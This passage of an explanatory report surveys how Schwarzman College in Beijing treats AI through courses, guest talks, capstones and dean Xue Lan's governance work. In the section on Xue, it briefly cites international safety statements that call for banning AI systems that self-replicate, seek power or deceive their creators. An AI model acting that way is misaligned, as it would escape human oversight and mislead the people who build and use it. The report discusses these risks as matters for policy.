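Half of the grade depends on a research paper of 15–20 double-spaced pages on a topic in Chinese science and technology. The midterm, a take-home essay exam, counts for 30% and class participation for 20%. Students who read Chinese may use Chinese sources if they give the original characters and a translation. The paper could therefore make up for the lack of government documents on the list. A student could also write about AI safety.

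Simon does not accept any paper written with ChatGPT. The rule is one short sentence and leaves unclear whether students may use AI to translate a source or correct their English. Simon also does not describe how to detect a violation, while the teacher of a China seminar for MBA students in the same packet plans to use AI detectors.

Students probably did not read everything. The College's guidance to teachers, which remains in the law syllabus, recommends no more than 40 pages per session. Simon assigned 141 pages from two books, plus an article, for the session on universities.

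### A new heading and a different course

In January 2025, Schwarzman College listed *S&T Policy and Innovation in China* (2025) under "other electives". By 31 August, it had moved the course, now listed as *Science and Technology Policy and Innovation in China* (2025), to China-related courses. Both categories are electives, so the course remained optional.

The description also changed. The January version closely follows Simon's syllabus and ends with self-reliance. The August version omits self-reliance and adds "the big push in semiconductors and artificial intelligence". It is very close to the undated text in Schwarzman Scholars' *Science And Technology Policy And Innovation In China*, which never mentioned self-reliance. Someone probably updated that text and added AI, which is a simpler explanation for the omission than a decision to play down the dispute with Washington. The addition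 suggests that AI was becoming more important to the course, though the syllabus in the 2026 packet is too old to confirm this.

Simon's choices also don't show how other teachers at the College handle AI. George Chen, who used to work at Meta, teaches a one-credit course called "Digital Society and Governance" and gives a whole session to AI governance, under the title "How AI will make our world more divided and less equal". All five required readings for the session are about AI ethics, regulation or risk, and none is on Simon's list. They include a study of how China makes its AI regulations and an article by Chen and Brian Wong calling for the United States and China to work together on AI risks. Two of the other three come from Microsoft, which is more than come from any government.

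## Guest lectures, capstones and accounts by Scholars

Scholars can also learn about AI from guest speakers and research it for their capstone. The talks are better documented publicly than the capstones, because the College advertises many of them on open signup pages.

### Talks on AI

At least ten events held at the College or run by the program have dealt with AI. Several signup pages give a weekday and date but no year, so the years for those events are inferred from the weekday and date.

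| Subject | Date | Event | Who could attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 10 November, year unknown | Ashley Llorens of Microsoft with Xue Lan | Tsinghua students and teachers came |
| Governance | 16 February 2024 | Panel on AI ethics and governance, London | Online registration, no stated limits |
| Governance | 22 May 2025 | Fabrizio Hochschild-Drummond on international AI governance | Tsinghua and Peking University, 100 seats |
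| Geopolitics | 27 September 2018 | Release of a report on China's AI development | Email registration, any organization |
| Geopolitics | 28 February, year unknown | Kai-Fu Lee on the age of AI | Not stated |
| Geopolitics | 15 April, probably 2020 | Kai-Fu Lee on AI's opportunities and challenges | Scholars, online |
| Geopolitics | 2 April 2025 | Panel on DeepSeek and the US–China contest | Tsinghua, 80 seats |
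| Geopolitics | 10 April 2026 | Kai-Fu Lee on AI in a multipolar world | Tsinghua and Peking University, 70 seats |
| Business | 21 May 2025 | Technology and AI in China, with visiting business students | Tsinghua's economics and management school, 30 seats |
| Business | 19 May 2026 | Visa Foundation lecture on commerce and AI | Tsinghua and Peking University, 150 seats; alumni |

The seats are for guests from outside the College, so they don't show how many Scholars attended. Scholars live in the building and could easily attend or skip a talk there.

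The Beijing talk with the clearest focus on governance was by Hochschild-Drummond, a former UN under-secretary-general. According to Schwarzman College's announcement, *International AI Governance*, he planned to draw on his career in global governance and technology before taking questions. It doesn't mention any particular rules or institutions.

More than 300 people from Tsinghua attended the conversation between Xue and Llorens, a vice president at Microsoft Research, according to a report Schwarzman College published afterwards. Llorens was optimistic that people could control AI's harmful side and pointed to the ethical guidelines that medical and biological researchers were writing. He also argued that countries should cooperate on basic research even when it brings no direct economic or military benefit. Xue warned that the risks could be huge but wanted to give the technology room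 to develop. Students asked about AI regulation, among other subjects.

The talks on geopolitics began earliest. Schwarzman College's *中国人工智能发展报告2018发布暨高端国际对话会* (2018) announced a symposium for the English edition of a report by the China Institute for Science and Technology Policy, a Tsinghua research center that Xue now directs. The report compared China's AI development with that of developed countries. Schwarzman College planned to follow Xue's presentation with a panel of speakers from Siemens, Hitachi, Microsoft and the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Because all the panelists were to come from companies, the discussion probably leaned toward industry.

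Lee, an investor who used to run Google's China business, has returned to the subject several times. According to Schwarzman College, he said in the February talk that the United States led in AI researchers and patents, but that China had young engineers, tough entrepreneurs and strong government support. In the online talk, the college reports, he argued that the largest market produces the most data and therefore the best AI. That argument works better for shopping and payment apps than for large language models, whose makers can collect much of their training text from the public internet. By 2026, the announced topics had changed. Schwarzman College's *AI in a Multipolar World* lists open-source models and the opportunities and risks for emerging economies.

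Schwarzman College's 2025 panel on DeepSeek featured Paul Triolo; Kaiser Kuo, a podcast host who used to handle international communications for the Chinese internet company Baidu; and Madeline Carr, who holds the Tencent-named chair. The panel could have been especially useful to Denis Simon's students, because his course was still running and had Triolo's work on its reading list.

The Visa Foundation lecture is the latest known AI event at the College. Schwarzman College's *The Inaugural Visa Foundation Lecture Series* credits large language models and AI agents with "a new leap in productivity". The first speaker listed is Oliver Jenkyn, a Visa executive on the foundation's board. Visa has a commercial interest in how AI agents will pay for things, so students had reason to listen critically. The other speakers were Xue and Fang Xinghai. Fang is a former vice chairman of China's securities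 regulator and could have given a regulator's view.

Schwarzman College's *Tech and AI in China* describes the other business event, a visit by 40 students from the Wharton School, an American business school. The visit included a talk on trustworthy AI for medical diagnosis. Scholars may not have been involved.

In London, the program works with the UK Tsinghua Association, an alumni group. Their 2024 evening event at Chatham House, a think tank, included a 45-minute panel on AI ethics and governance. The association's *AI and Current Affairs* (2024) lists the speakers as a Tsinghua economist, a privacy researcher from Imperial College London and a former Scholar, Sihao Huang, who was working with Britain's AI Safety Institute.

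The next two London forums covered broader topics. The 2025 panel, announced by the UK Tsinghua Association (2025), was on whether geopolitics, economics and technology were becoming zero-sum, and one speaker advised governments on using AI. The 2026 keynote session covered AI governance, US–China relations and Europe's place in the world, according to UK Tsinghua Association's *The 3rd UKTA* (2026). Admissions or outreach staff opened or closed all three evenings, so the forums were partly recruitment events and are weak evidence of what Scholars learn in Beijing.

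### Xue Lan's work on AI governance

Tsinghua University lists Dean Xue as head of its Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), chair of China's national expert committee on AI governance, and a counsellor to the State Council, China's cabinet. He has a doctorate in engineering and public policy from Carnegie Mellon University in the United States and has taught at Tsinghua since 1996.

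Part of Xue's argument for regulation is that it protects the technology. Asked about the AI ethics norms China released in 2021, he said small problems can build up until the whole of society turns against a technology, according to Tsinghua University. He described innovation and governance as two wheels that should move AI forward together.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which brings together Chinese, Western and other scientists and policy experts, also lists Xue as a signatory of two 2024 statements on the most extreme AI risks. The first, from Beijing in March, calls for a ban on developing AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human help, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction. The second, from Venice in September, describes AI safety as a "global public good" and proposes international agreements for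 AI emergencies, along with research on how to check developers' and governments' safety claims.

Xue also attended the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, but it is unclear whether he signed its statement on AI deception. IDAIS marks only one person as a signatory, so its list is probably incomplete. Zeng Yi, who probably teaches the College's AI ethics course, signed both statements that Xue signed.

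Xue and Zeng appeared on 30 April 2026 at a public meeting on Capitol Hill about existential risks from AI. Senator Bernie Sanders convened and chaired it, according to I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026). They apparently joined from China, since Sanders thanked them for being up at seven in the morning.

Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* includes a transcript in which Xue says international efforts on AI are fragmented because the risks are uncertain, technology changes faster than rules, and geopolitical rivalry makes it hard for the leading countries to cooperate. He describes China's approach as "agile governance", in which officials issue rules quickly, accept that there will be gaps and fill them later. They also try to work with companies to find risks, and avoid heavy punishment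 unless there is a clear danger to the public.

Xue also rejected the idea of an AI race between the United States and China, arguing that a disruptive invention could come from anywhere. That is a fair point about companies, but it doesn't show that the two governments aren't competing. His case for cooperation on safety standards is stronger, since it only requires that an accident in one country could harm the other.

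The meeting drew criticism in the United States. A *Washington Post* editorial called Sanders's idea of AI cooperation a dangerous fantasy, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting another country set the global standard. Fox News referred to "Chinese AI governance officials", a label that is partly fair to Xue, an academic who also chairs a national committee. The critics were attacking Sanders's policy, not Schwarzman Scholars.

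Xue gave a longer account of AI's effects on society in a speech that Tsinghua published in July 2026. He compared today's language models to early car engines, which changed society only after countries had built roads and introduced driver's licenses, insurance and traffic laws. According to the translation in Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026), he recalled California officials telling him that self-driving trucks were technically ready for the highway, but that they expected slow adoption because truck drivers' unions were strongly opposed. Xue draws partly on the social construction of technology, the approach Carr planned to use to compare national AI policies.

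All of this is Xue's work outside the classroom. Scholars can hear him speak about AI at College events, but his posts and signatures don't show what the College's teachers cover.

### Capstones on AI and other technologies

The capstone lets Scholars study AI in far more depth than the core course does. In 2022, Scholars could write a research paper individually or work in a group with a local organization on a question about China. The program's current list of capstone formats does not include the research paper.

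Only one publicized capstone is clearly about AI. In its report on the June 2025 commencement, Schwarzman Scholars (2025) praised work on "the use of artificial intelligence in the global financial system". It didn't give the title or author, so the project's method and findings are unknown. Schwarzman Scholars (2026) didn't name any capstones in the next year's report.

Two other projects were on subjects related to technology governance. One, from the class that graduated in 2022, examined global policy on non-fungible tokens, which are digital records of ownership, often for art. In the other, Nainika Sudheedra of the class of 2024 examined how abandoned satellites and other debris are crowding the space around Earth. Schwarzman Scholars reports that Sudheedra used research from American and Chinese experts.

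There seems to be no public archive of capstones, and the program's publicity covers few of them. Three of its articles and a podcast name 13 topics in total, while the program has more than 1,300 graduates. Even if every graduate had worked in a group of five, the size of one prizewinning team, they would have completed about 260 capstones. The 13 topics are therefore at most 5% of the total, and dozens of projects on AI could be missing from the publicity.

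Some Scholars certainly have the background to write one. Huang, the former Scholar on the London panel, studied physics and electrical engineering at MIT before spending 2022–23 in Beijing focusing on semiconductor policy and US–China relations. The Harvard Crimson reported that Maya Rosen, selected for the 2025–26 class, planned to study science and technology governance. *Two Bruins selected as Schwarzman Scholars* (McCormack, 2026) reports that Su Cizem, selected for the following class, was already working on global AI governance. These examples show that the program attracts people interested in the field, but Rosen and Cizem described their interests before taking any classes in Beijing.

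### Research on sensitive subjects

The most detailed account of a Scholar's work on a politically sensitive subject is Kuo's (2024) interview with Shawn Haq, in *Schwarzman Scholars Capstone Showcase*. Haq, a member of the class of 2023, compared American and Chinese experts' views of the dispute over Taiwan, which Beijing claims as part of China. Haq spoke to 21 American and 30 Chinese experts, usually for an hour or two, and gave each a multiple-choice survey.

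Haq found that both groups thought Beijing wanted unification mainly for nationalist, historical and ideological reasons. But most of the Americans thought the United States was protecting its credibility and its alliances in Asia, while most of the Chinese thought it wanted to contain China.

Haq also asked the Chinese experts whether they would personally support using force. If Taiwan opposed unification without declaring independence, and China had the military strength to take it, 19% said they would strongly support an attack. If Taiwan formally declared independence, support rose to 65.4%. These percentages fit 26 respondents better than 30, so a few experts probably didn't answer.

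A Scholar could therefore ask Chinese experts blunt questions about a possible war. Haq had help from well-connected advisers, including a Tsinghua professor and Susan Shirk, a former US diplomat. Experts at government think tanks were harder to reach. Haq agreed with Kuo that the people least willing to talk to foreigners may have the most influence, so the survey could understate support for force among the most influential experts.

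In 2025, the College gave an Outstanding Capstone Award to Eric Stinehart's case study of the Beijing Queer Film Festival, a sensitive social subject. His award is better evidence of what the College itself accepts than Haq's prize, which came from a showcase with outside judges.

Both accounts are success stories, though, and neither is about AI teaching. A Scholar who dropped a topic after a teacher's warning would be unlikely to appear in the program's publicity or win a prize. Private interviews and written research also differ from class discussion, where a Chinese student might worry about how classmates would repeat a remark.

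### Independence and corporate ties

A program at a Chinese state university faces obvious questions about independence, especially when its dean advises the government. Its corporate ties raise a separate concern. Besides the chairs named after companies, six of the ten AI events in the table had a speaker from a technology company, an AI investor or Visa. Industry speakers know things about AI that few academics do, but like Tencent, they have a stake in how AI is regulated.

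The program presents its location as a strength because its purpose is to promote understanding between China and the rest of the world. At the 2026 commencement, Stephen Schwarzman named "intellectual openness" among the program's core values, and Xue encouraged graduates to be open to views different from their own. These are general principles, not answers to a specific complaint, and they don't explain what protection a teacher or student would have after criticizing Chinese policy.

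For AI, a good test would be whether Scholars can discuss Chinese surveillance as critically as American export controls. The College covers surveillance in its AI ethics course and export controls in Simon's elective. An account from someone who took both courses would be more useful than event notices.
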